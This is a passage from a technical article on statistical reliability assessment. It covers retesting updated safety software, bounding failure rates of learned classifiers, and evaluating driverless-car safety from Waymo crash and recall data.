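| After 1,000 clean demands | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

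A program with a pfd of 10⁻² has almost no chance of passing 1,000 demands, so under the old distribution a run without failures is almost proof that the program is good. A program with a pfd of 10⁻³ passes 37% of the time, so after the improvement, testing may well miss a program it would have caught before. An assessor who reuses the old distribution therefore ends up with a figure five times too low.

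The same thing happens with smooth distributions. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old version's pfd has a Beta distribution with an average of about 10⁻³. If we reuse that distribution for the new version, its expected pfd after 100,000 demands without a failure is 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. But even if we are certain that the new version is an improvement, its expected pfd could still be as high as 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times that figure.

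The mathematics also applies when unchanged software moves to an environment that engineers believe is no harder. Littlewood and colleagues mention the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance unit, which was reused in Ariane 5. The belief that the new rocket would be no more demanding was wrong, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.

### Evidence for an improvement

An assessor who is 90% confident that a new version is no worse than the old one needs grounds for that figure. In 2020 Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on this belief. Salako and colleagues describe six situations that could support such a number, including some where the software changes and others where only its environment does.

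| Evidence | What it supports | Why some doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| Developers built a replacement to the same specification with better methods and staff | The new version is probably no worse | A good process sometimes produces a poor program |
| Developers removed known defects | The new version is probably no worse, however reliable the old one was | Some repairs add faults |
| Developers added an independent safety monitor | The same | Added safety equipment occasionally does harm |
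| Earlier tests overrepresented demands that strain the hardware | Real use is probably no harder than the tests, whatever the pfd was in them | The testers may have picked the wrong demands |
| Earlier tests overrepresented demands that tend to expose design faults | The expected pfd is no higher in real use | This program's faults may lie elsewhere |
| An off-the-shelf unit moves to a gentler environment | The unit will probably do no worse | It may do much worse on inputs that are new to it |

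The case is most direct for the added monitor. If the monitor can only add shutdowns, the old system would also have failed on every demand where the new one fails. The case is harder to make for replacing a component, even when the new one is more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if the component's specification is wrong, a new component that follows it more faithfully can make the whole system worse.

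The wording of the belief matters as much as the percentage. Consider three statements that an assessor might treat as the same:

- The new version is 95% likely to be no worse than the old one.
- It is 95% likely that the old pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ and that the new version is no worse.
- However reliable the old version turns out to be, the new one is 95% likely to be no worse.

The second statement gives 95% confidence, before any testing, that the new pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. The first gives no such figure because it includes no claim about how good the old version was. It also allows all of the 5% doubt to fall on the cases in which the old version was excellent, so the old version's good record may not be evidence that the new one is good. The third rules this out by spreading the doubt evenly across all cases, so a long clean record for the old version leaves the 95% unchanged.

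Salako and colleagues compared the three forms using a clean record of moderate length for the old version. The second form gave the most confidence in the new version, followed by the third and then the first. When the old version's record was very long, the third form needed the fewest new tests. They warn assessors not to choose a statement because it gives the best result, since only the evidence can justify a statement.

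### How a long clean record can raise the number of tests

Salako and colleagues' formulas lead to an odd result when the old version has run for a very long time. Suppose the assessor of the reactor software wants 95% confidence that the new version's pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. The assessor is 90% sure of each version that its pfd is at most 10⁻⁶, which was the developers' goal, and 95% sure that the new version is no worse. The least favourable prior then contains four possibilities:

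- both versions have a pfd of 10⁻⁶ (85%)
- both have a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ (5%)
- the old version is perfect and the new one is just above 10⁻⁴ (5%)
- the old version always fails and the new one has a pfd of 10⁻⁶ (5%).

The next table shows how many clean demands the new version needs, depending on the old version's record.

| Clean demands on the old version | Clean demands needed on the new version |
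|---|---|
| 0 | 7,500 |
| 100 | 8,100 |
| 10,000 | 4,400 |
| 46,000 | 1,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,200 |
| 10,000,000 | 102,000 |

A short record slightly increases the new testing required, because a single success rules out the fourth possibility, which was favourable to the new version. A longer record reduces the testing required by making the second possibility unlikely. The best length is about 46,000 demands, which cuts the new testing by more than three quarters. For 99% confidence, the same record only reduces the requirement from about 24,200 demands to 18,400.

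Beyond that, a longer failure-free record for the old version starts to reduce confidence in the new one. An old version with a pfd of 10⁻⁶ has a 37% chance of handling a million demands without a failure, while a perfect one always does. The record therefore makes the third possibility more likely, in which the old version is perfect and the new one is inadequate.

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody would believe this. They agree that experience would not usually support it, but nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. An assessor who finds it absurd should look for evidence that justifies a further belief. For example, stating a probability that both versions are perfect would limit the effect, because a long clean record supports that possibility just as strongly. The third wording above only slows the rise.

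Weak confidence that the new version is no worse gives no benefit. If the assessor is 80% sure instead of 95%, any clean record for the old version raises the requirement to at least 8,700 demands. The 20% doubt is large enough to cover every case in which the new version is inadequate, so all of those cases can coincide with an excellent old version.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the approach to a driverless car that has worked through a winter and now faces summer in the same city. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, and they use this difference to support 90% confidence that the car will do no worse in summer. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. They keep the software fixed and leave updates to future work.

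### Deciding how much to retest after an update

These results suggest an order of work for an assessor who receives an updated program.

1. Work out what a full retest would cost. For the reactor software, a target of 10⁻³ takes only three and a half days of testing, so there is little point in arguing about the old record. A target of 10⁻⁵ takes almost a year, and there the old record may be worth using.

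2. List everything that has changed, including the compiler, settings, hardware and conditions of use. French rules for driverless transport treat a modification as substantial if it changes the safety assessment, however few lines of code it involves. The assessor cannot take this step if a supplier changes the software without notice, as can happen with hosted language models.

3. If only the use has changed, recalculate before retesting. Wohlin proposes estimating how many faults remain in each part of the program, then simulating the new pattern of use to see how often it would reach them. In an invented telephone example, eight faults remained and most of the simulated times between failures fell short of the requirement, so the developers would have to test further before the change. The method depends on fault estimates, which are often poor, so it is better at giving a warning than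 at justifying less testing.

4. Run recorded demands through both versions and examine every difference. This is a cheap way to find mistakes. The results count towards the pfd only if the demands are a random sample of current use and the developers did not use them while making the change.

5. Write down the confidence that the new version is no worse, and the exact form of the belief, before seeing the new test results. Past updates are the best source. By the (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) rule, 18 similar updates that all left the software no worse support 95%. Few developers can show this, because a slightly worse version may run for years without a failure.

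6. Calculate the number of clean demands with and without the old record. If the record raises the number, look for a justified belief that the calculation leaves out. If there is none, run the larger number.

7. Test the new version on its current operational profile. If it fails, the repaired program is another new version, and the stopping rules that count past failures apply to it.

8. Put the new version into service gradually. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, observe that an aircraft type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. Those tests need to support only the first six months with a small fleet. If that period passes without a failure, it adds to the evidence for the next six months with a larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in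 *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, develop the same idea for driverless cars, limiting the scale of operation so that the risk stays acceptable at each stage.

The operator should log the version, the conditions and the type of every failure during this period, because the next update will depend on this record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs which count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

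## Assigning a number to a learned classifier

A run of random tests without a failure supports the same bound whether people wrote the program or fitted it to data, because the formula uses only the test results. Suppose a driverless train uses a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to read each signal in its camera images as red or green. If the classifier reads 4,603 signals correctly, all drawn at random from real use, the assessor can claim with 99% confidence that it misreads fewer than one in 1,000. This claim requires that the version stay fixed and the images follow the operational profile. Zhao points out that a public dataset is only a proxy for that profile until somebody establishes how the two are related.

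### Evidence that weakens

For conventional software, the assessor can add evidence from the specification, the code, proofs and earlier versions, but most of it is less useful for a classifier. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a red signal, so reviewers have no full specification to check the program against. Reading the code doesn't help much either, because a reviewer can confirm that the program multiplies its matrices correctly and still not know whether it will recognise a red light in fog. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, note that aviation and medical-device standards rely on inspecting source code and control flow, whereas a neural network's behaviour is spread across learned weights that are hard to analyse that way.

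Proofs exist for small networks, but the computation can grow very rapidly with network size. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. One exact method took hours on 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance and did not finish within a 24-hour limit on slightly larger problems. Engineers usually try to prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an image do not change the classifier's answer. A robust answer can still be wrong, since a classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust.

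In many classifiers, a change to the input too small for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Random tests already account for them to the extent that they occur in real use. But the assessor cannot assume that a classifier that is right about one image will be right about a nearly identical one, or that test results will still hold after the camera's lens is changed.

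Correct labels can also take a lot of work to produce. The railway's records show which signals were red, but people have to label a medical scan or a half-hidden pedestrian. At 30 seconds an image, the 460,515 images needed for a bound of 10⁻⁵ would take one person about 3,800 hours. If that person mislabels one image in 1,000, about 460 false alarms will need re-examining. A second model could label the images faster, but it may share the classifier's errors. Labelling is harder still when the classifier's output changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that makes a vehicle brake. A safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it.

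The assessor also can no longer rely on the belief that the program may be perfect, which roughly halved the number of tests for conventional software. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets in which errors persisted, and they set a lower limit on a classifier's failure probability. They also found that the assessor should set a separate limit for each type of error. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the train's classifier is good enough, and the classifier then reads a red signal as green. In the worst case, all of that 90% was belief in a classifier whose only errors are needless stops. The misreading permanently reduces that belief to zero, just as one failure did to a belief in perfection. An assessor whose log records only "one failure", without its type, would miss this and calculate a finite number of further tests. A small lower limit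 on the probability of each type of error prevents the problem.

Finally, retraining usually adjusts weights throughout the network, so improving a classifier's performance in fog may also change its answers in sunshine. The new version may have no unchanged part that the old record still applies to.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

One response to these difficulties is to combine the operational profile with robustness tests. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for this, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends it to images and robots. Both papers estimate the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), which is the pfd with each input treated as a demand. For a video camera,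 the second paper counts only the frame in which an object first appears, because successive frames are not independent.

The method has four steps.

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that the correct label is the same throughout each one. Earlier research found that, in common image datasets, images with different labels are always some minimum distance apart. The assessor measures the smallest such distance in the data and makes the cells slightly smaller.

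2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that an input in real use falls in cell i. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a smooth bump on every recorded input and adding up the bumps. It needs no labels. Refitting the curve to random resamples of the data shows how uncertain it is.

3. Estimate the share λᵢ of wrong answers in each cell by running the classifier on random inputs from it. If the cell contains labelled data, their label is the correct answer. If it is empty, the classifier's own most frequent answer counts as correct. A cell that contains conflicting labels counts as always wrong.

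4. Multiply and add:

pmi = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

Real cells are tiny, but three large ones of equal size show the arithmetic for the train.

| Cell | Share of use | Share of wrong answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear light | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Low sun | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0020 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0038 |

The classifier misreads about one signal in 263, and more than half of the misreadings happen in low sun, which makes up 1% of use. A plain average of the misreading rates in the three cells would be 0.07, because it gives low sun the same weight as clear light.

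Each estimate has a variance V, a measure of its uncertainty. If all the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is

V[pmi] = Σ (λᵢ² V[Opᵢ] + Opᵢ² V[λᵢ] + V[Opᵢ] V[λᵢ]).

Suppose the shares of use come from a log of 1,000 signals, and the tester ran 10,000 images in each cell. The standard deviation of the pmi is then about 0.0007, and the upper bound with 97.5% confidence is 0.0038 + 1.96 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.0052. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the share of low sun, so logging more journeys would tighten the bound far more than testing more images would.

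### Results on points, pictures and robots

Zhao and colleagues began with a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier must separate two kinds of points on a square. The points can stand for red and green traffic lights. They divided the square into 62,500 cells, then tried two similar sets of points and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories).

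| Dataset | Errors on test data | Plain average over cells | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

For the Siemens points, they give a 97.5% upper confidence bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That bound is correct only if 0.000004, which they list as a variance, is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is 0.88%.

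Dong and colleagues later changed how the method handles images. Their estimate for an MNIST classifier with the same training and test errors as before fell from 3.65% to 0.047%, while the CIFAR-10 estimate rose to 31.5%. With adversarial training, which replaces the training images with versions altered to mislead the classifier, the CIFAR-10 pmi fell to 9.7%, but the error rate on ordinary test images rose from 8.5% to 16.3%.

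They then applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipes and gas tanks. They used a hazard analysis to trace how a misclassified object could bring the robot too close to the equipment. They suggested basing the safety target on the records of human divers and remote operators, but noted that such statistics may be lacking. The results appear only as curves, which show a lower pmi after adversarial training.

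Retraining can harm a classifier's performance on some classes much more than on others. In a test on a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, the average score for finding and naming signs fell from 0.99 to 0.80 after adversarial training, where 1 is perfect. The score for the one-way sign fell from 0.99 to 0.52, while the score for the cross sign hardly changed, so an assessor who retested only the cross sign would have missed the decline.

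In another case, a decision tree with 11 inputs predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The method's estimate for this tree agreed with the one from plain random sampling of 100,000 inputs.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The MNIST figures can't all estimate the same quantity. If the test images represent real use, as the method assumes, then the share that the classifier gets wrong is already an unbiased estimate of the pmi. With 235 errors in 10,000 test images, the pmi should lie between about 2.1% and 2.6%. The first version of the method gave a figure above that range, and the second gave one about fifty times lower than the test error.

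Part of the explanation may be the way the second version weights images. Dong and colleagues pick random recorded images, test the region around each, and weight the result by how common such images are. If the recorded images reflect real use, common kinds already appear more often, so the weights count their frequency twice. In the three-cell example, that mistake would lower the pmi from 0.0038 to 0.0011. The number of regions tested, 70,000, also equals the size of the whole MNIST collection, including its 60,000 training images, so the test may have included images the classifier was trained on, where classifiers usually do better.

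Empty cells cause a different error. Suppose no labelled image shows low sun, and the classifier misreads 90% of signals in that light. The method treats the classifier's most frequent answer as correct. Here that answer is wrong, so the method records an error rate of 10%. The estimated pmi is 0.0028, but the true figure is 0.0108. Zhao and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where a classifier has regions of very poor performance, and those are the regions an assessor most needs to find.

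The cell size is also uncertain. The smallest distance between differently labelled Siemens points was 0.004013, and the cells were 0.004 wide, a margin of about 0.3%. More data can reduce this distance but not increase it, so a single new pair of points could make the cells too large. Dong and colleagues recommend monitoring the distance and redrawing the cells when it changes significantly.

Images have too many cells to test them all. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's range in two gives about 10²³⁶ cells. Both versions therefore compress each image to a few numbers, eight for MNIST, and estimate the operational profile from those. The first version then tested only the most common cells. For MNIST, this meant 170,000 cells at 0.43 seconds each, or about 20 hours of computing. The tests inside a region add uniform random noise to an image, which may poorly imitate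 rain, glare or a dirty lens.

The cell method is therefore useful for finding where a classifier is fragile, but its pmi is not yet suitable for a safety case. For the train, a random sample of correctly labelled signals gives a more trustworthy bound with fewer assumptions.

### Later methods

Researchers have since kept weighting by use but relaxed some of the other assumptions. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides demands into a few groups of similar difficulty, tests each group directly, and allows for uncertainty about how often demands from each group occur. This method and the one in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) were designed for language models, but the calculation also works for the train.

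Suppose a log of 100 signals includes 90 in clear light, nine in rain and one in low sun. The assessor adds a small number of imaginary signals, say two, and places them where they change the pmi most in either direction. The pmi is 0.0037 if both are in clear light and 0.0076 if both are in low sun. The assessor can then report this range instead of a single figure that assumes the exact mix is known.

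Other researchers estimate accuracy from a sample but are selective about which images to label. One method that Dong and colleagues describe picks images that the classifier probably got wrong, then corrects the estimate for this selection, much as importance sampling does for conventional tests. *DeepSample* (2024) also uses sampling to estimate a neural network's accuracy in operation. These methods need fewer true labels, and they use those labels rather than the classifier's own output to determine whether its answers are correct.

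### A statistical certificate

In April 2026 Levy and Perl proposed turning such measurements into a certificate for regulators. They point out that the EU's AI Act requires evidence of accuracy and robustness from high-risk systems but sets no failure probability. Under their scheme, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then tests the system against both, without needing access to its internals, and repeats the test after every significant update.

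The test makes many small random changes to one image and records the classifier's confidence in its most likely wrong answer each time. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them if necessary, and uses the fit to estimate the chance that the classifier will choose a wrong answer. A companion tool averages this chance over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

On small networks, the results differed from exact calculations by less than one percentage point. That accuracy is encouraging for a limit of 5%, but not for the 10⁻⁹ that Levy and Perl use in their automatic emergency braking example. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score about six standard deviations from the average, and an ordinary sample contains no scores that far out to confirm the shape of the curve.

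The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of n independent values between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. The chance that the sample average is too low by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For confidence 1 − α, the tester therefore needs

n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2t²).

Certifying a limit of δ requires a margin t no larger than δ, even if every score in the sample is perfect. The number of tests therefore grows with the square of 1/δ, whereas the number needed for a clean run grows only in proportion to 1/δ.

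| Limit, 99% confidence | Clean run | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 459 | 23,026 |
| 10⁻³ | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,050 | 230 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million images a second, the clean run for 10⁻⁹ would take 77 minutes and the Hoeffding sample about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl call Hoeffding's inequality notoriously conservative but do not give the sample size for their example. A tester could avoid most of this testing time by making one random change to each image, recording a pass or a failure, and using the clean-run formula. But billions of independent, correctly labelled images of pedestrians would still be hard to find.

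Two further problems would remain with any sample size. The test starts only from images that the classifier already gets right, so it doesn't count pedestrians that the classifier misses in undisturbed images. The example also compares a probability per image with a limit from aviation of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At ten images a second, an hour contains 36,000 images, so the limit per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

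The braking example includes no measurements, so the scheme is still untried on a real safety system. But its division of labour is sound, because a developer who must meet a published δ can't quietly choose a limit that the product happens to pass.

### Current recommendations and standards

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026) reviews the field and concludes that engineers can start with established methods. It recommends writing a reliability case before giving a system more autonomy. The case states the intended function, the operating conditions, what counts as a failure, the measures, the test evidence, the monitoring, and what would make the evidence out of date. The developer should document any change to the model and retest whatever it affects, which is usually everything when a classifier is retrained.

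They also recommend stress tests. In one experiment they describe, researchers attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with altered images of set strengths and counted its mistakes as they retrained it. Growth models tracked the discovery of failures more closely when they included the strength and mix of the attacks. But accuracy sometimes fell before it recovered, so the researchers could not assume that the latest retraining was an improvement. The failure rate under attack is not a pmi, because nobody knows how often such images occur in use.

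Pan and colleagues want systems to abstain when uncertain and pass the decision to a person. For the train, that could mean stopping before a signal the classifier can't read. The claim then needs a separate limit on needless stops, just as the reactor software needed one on needless trips.

International standards have begun to cover learned components. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, is a technical report, so it offers guidance, not requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. According to Salako and Muhammad, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts existing safety standards to AI in road vehicles.

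TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will contain requirements. ISO/IEC was still preparing it in spring 2026, and on 11 April closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for processes, methods and architectures, for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The British standards body BSI says the series applies to all types of AI and includes specific details on machine learning. Neither description mentions a method for calculating a classifier's failure probability.

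An existing calculation covers the case where a conventional function guards the AI. Suppose the train's classifier misreads one red signal in 1,000, and a simple trackside device stops any train that passes a red signal. If the assessor is 90% sure that the device's design is perfect, Littlewood and Rushby's product rule puts the probability that a design failure leaves the train running past a red signal at no more than 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. Hardware breakdowns need a separate allowance. The rule would not help if the device were another learned classifier, because no assessor could justify being 90% sure that its design was perfect.

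## Driverless cars: numbers from the road

A driverless car uses learned classifiers to recognise what is around it, but its most serious failures are crashes, which are much easier to recognise than misread images and don't require anyone to label pictures. Real traffic supplies the operational profile, and the cars have driven far enough on public roads for an assessor to test some claims about them directly.

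### The distance needed to match human drivers

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. For 95% confidence, the formula for a clean run gives

2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

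A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Showing an improvement takes much longer. Suppose the cars' true rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure is the distance at which the gap of 0.218 between the two rates equals 1.645 standard errors:

0.872 × 10⁻⁸ × (1.645 ÷ (0.218 × 10⁻⁸))² ≈ 4.97 billion miles.

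Even then, a car that really is 20% better has only about a 50% chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 11 billion miles, by the same approximation.

These distances don't take into account anything the developers knew before road testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adds that knowledge with conservative Bayesian inference. In its example, the developers aim for a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure that they have achieved it needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars match human drivers. An assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million. The method reduces the distance needed only if the assessor is at least about 50% sure at the start that the developers met their goal.

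Such confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and has no learned parts, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from these cars.

After one death, the 90%-sure assessor would need about 1.6 billion miles by their formula, instead of 69 million. They assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. In the worst case, the assessor's 90% belief is entirely that the rate equals this floor, and a single death nearly refutes it. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the requirement falls to about 0.9 billion miles, so the answer depends heavily on the floor, which nobody has measured.

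### Predicting when the test driver takes over

The calculations above also assume that the car stays the same, but developers update its software throughout testing. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried growth models on a more frequent event, the disengagement, in which a human test driver takes over. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had reported 528 disengagements to California over 51 months.

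Eight models each predicted the median distance to the next disengagement. Goel and Okumoto's model was too optimistic, as it was earlier for the command and control system, and Littlewood and Verrall's was too pessimistic. Musa and Okumoto's model had the least bias. Recalibration removed most of the bias from the others and brought their predictions closer together. By the end, the best estimate of the median was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

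Waymo had reported only monthly totals, which are coarser than the method requires, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random points within each month and repeated this to see whether the results changed. Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety, because a cautious driver takes over when there is no danger, and a driver who has learned to trust the car may take over too late. Zhao and colleagues warn that judging companies by this number would reward them for improving it instead of safety. They recommend growth models for planning tests but rule them out for deciding whether a car is safe, because the trend may no longer hold after the latest update.

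### Waymo's crash record

Since then Waymo has removed the test driver from its taxis, and crashes have replaced disengagements as the evidence. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026 on its safety data page. The table compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the rates and differences Waymo publishes.

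| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's crash data come from reports it must file under federal rules, and they include crashes regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Both sets of figures count vehicles in crashes. A typical crash involves more than one vehicle, so the national police-reported rate is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing one company's crashed vehicles with the national crash rate would therefore make the company look nearly twice as bad as it should.

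Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for location, because crashes are more common in dense districts, where its taxis spend much of their time. It weights the human crash rate in each small area by the miles its own cars drove there. The adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo cannot make a similar adjustment for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. It excludes freeways from the comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them.

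The federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. This correction is the least certain number in the method, and Waymo says it may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The airbag comparison uses no correction, and there Waymo's rate is 82% lower, the same as in the corrected injury comparison.

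Chance adds little uncertainty to the injury figure. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its intervals, gives a 95% range of about 157 to 210 for a count of 182. If the benchmark is treated as exact, that puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. For serious injuries, the count is three and the range for the reduction is wider, at 85% to 99%. These intervals cover only chance variation in the counts, so any error in the benchmark would add to the uncertainty.

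Two further objections are weak. One is that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The other is that the human average includes drivers of old cars. But Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than the general population.

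An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge which of the companies' many minor incidents an ordinary driver would have reported, and they counted 64 for the driverless Waymo cars. If they had counted twice as many, the cars' crash rate would still have been about 37% below the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles given in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

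IIHS found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The IIHS figure includes crashes without injuries and covers earlier years, which may explain part of the gap. The study relies on mileage data from Waymo, the only company that discloses its mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

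### What the distance shows about deaths

At a human rate of about one death per 100 million miles, we would expect an average of 2.7 deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have no deaths over that distance about 7% of the time. So even a record of no deaths would not quite give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

Waymo does not publish deaths separately because it considers the distance driven too short for a meaningful comparison. It counts three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless a fatal crash is missing because the company could not get the police report. The table shows what an assessor could claim for each possible number of fatal crashes.

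| Fatal crashes | Upper bound per 100 million miles, 95% confidence | Total miles needed to claim one per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 300 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 474 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 630 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 775 million |

The human rate here is a round number. A proper comparison would count vehicles in fatal crashes on the same streets that the driverless cars use, which gives a different benchmark from deaths per mile on all roads.

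Waymo is now covering these distances quickly. Quartz (2026) reports that its cars had driven over 220 million miles through March, so they drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, about 200 million miles a year, they would reach 474 million miles around June 2027. If they reduce deaths by 82% compared with human drivers, the same reduction as for injury crashes, that distance would give a 79% chance of showing that their death rate is lower. If they only halve the death rate, an 80% chance would take about two billion miles, or ten years at the same pace. Kalra and Paddock's test for a 20% improvement would take about 25 years.

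The drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely but doesn't guarantee one, since fatal crashes more often involve high speeds. Waymo researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The Waymo software avoided all of them when it drove the car that had started the crash, and 82% when it drove the other car. These results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and they cover only crashes that human drivers caused, so they leave out deaths that a driverless car might cause in situations a human driver would have handled easily.

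### Changing software and new cities

Waymo's cars drove the 271.3 million miles using many versions of the software. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports an objection from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, that the technology may have changed since the cars recorded many of those miles. Suppose an update in April 2026 had doubled the rate of injury crashes. The pooled rate would have risen from 0.67 to about 0.80 per million miles by the end of June, and Waymo could still have reported 79% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

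Waymo replies that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool versions and even manufacturers. Waymo is right about deaths, but its fleet now drives enough miles to split the injury data. Three months of driving should produce about 34 injury crashes at the usual rate and 68 at double that rate, a difference that is hard to miss. Results by quarter or by major release would answer much of Reimer's objection.

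The company also says that it decides whether a new version is safe before release, using a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by test evidence. It treats the crash record only as a later check on this process. The public can see the crash record in detail, but an assessor of the next release would depend mostly on the safety case.

New cities raise the same difficulty as new software, because evidence from one place supports a claim about another only if driving there is no harder. The published comparison covers five areas, while Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 with driverless rides by November 2026. The newest of the five have little data. Around Atlanta, the cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would average only 1.9 over that distance and would have none about 15% of the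 time. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the record has no direct evidence about driving in snow.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. By summer 2026, it had identified at least 13 times its cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Six were in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. In some cases the cars failed to detect the closure signs, and in others they prioritized avoiding another hazard.

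Waymo stopped freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The software repair began on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the federal recall notice. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

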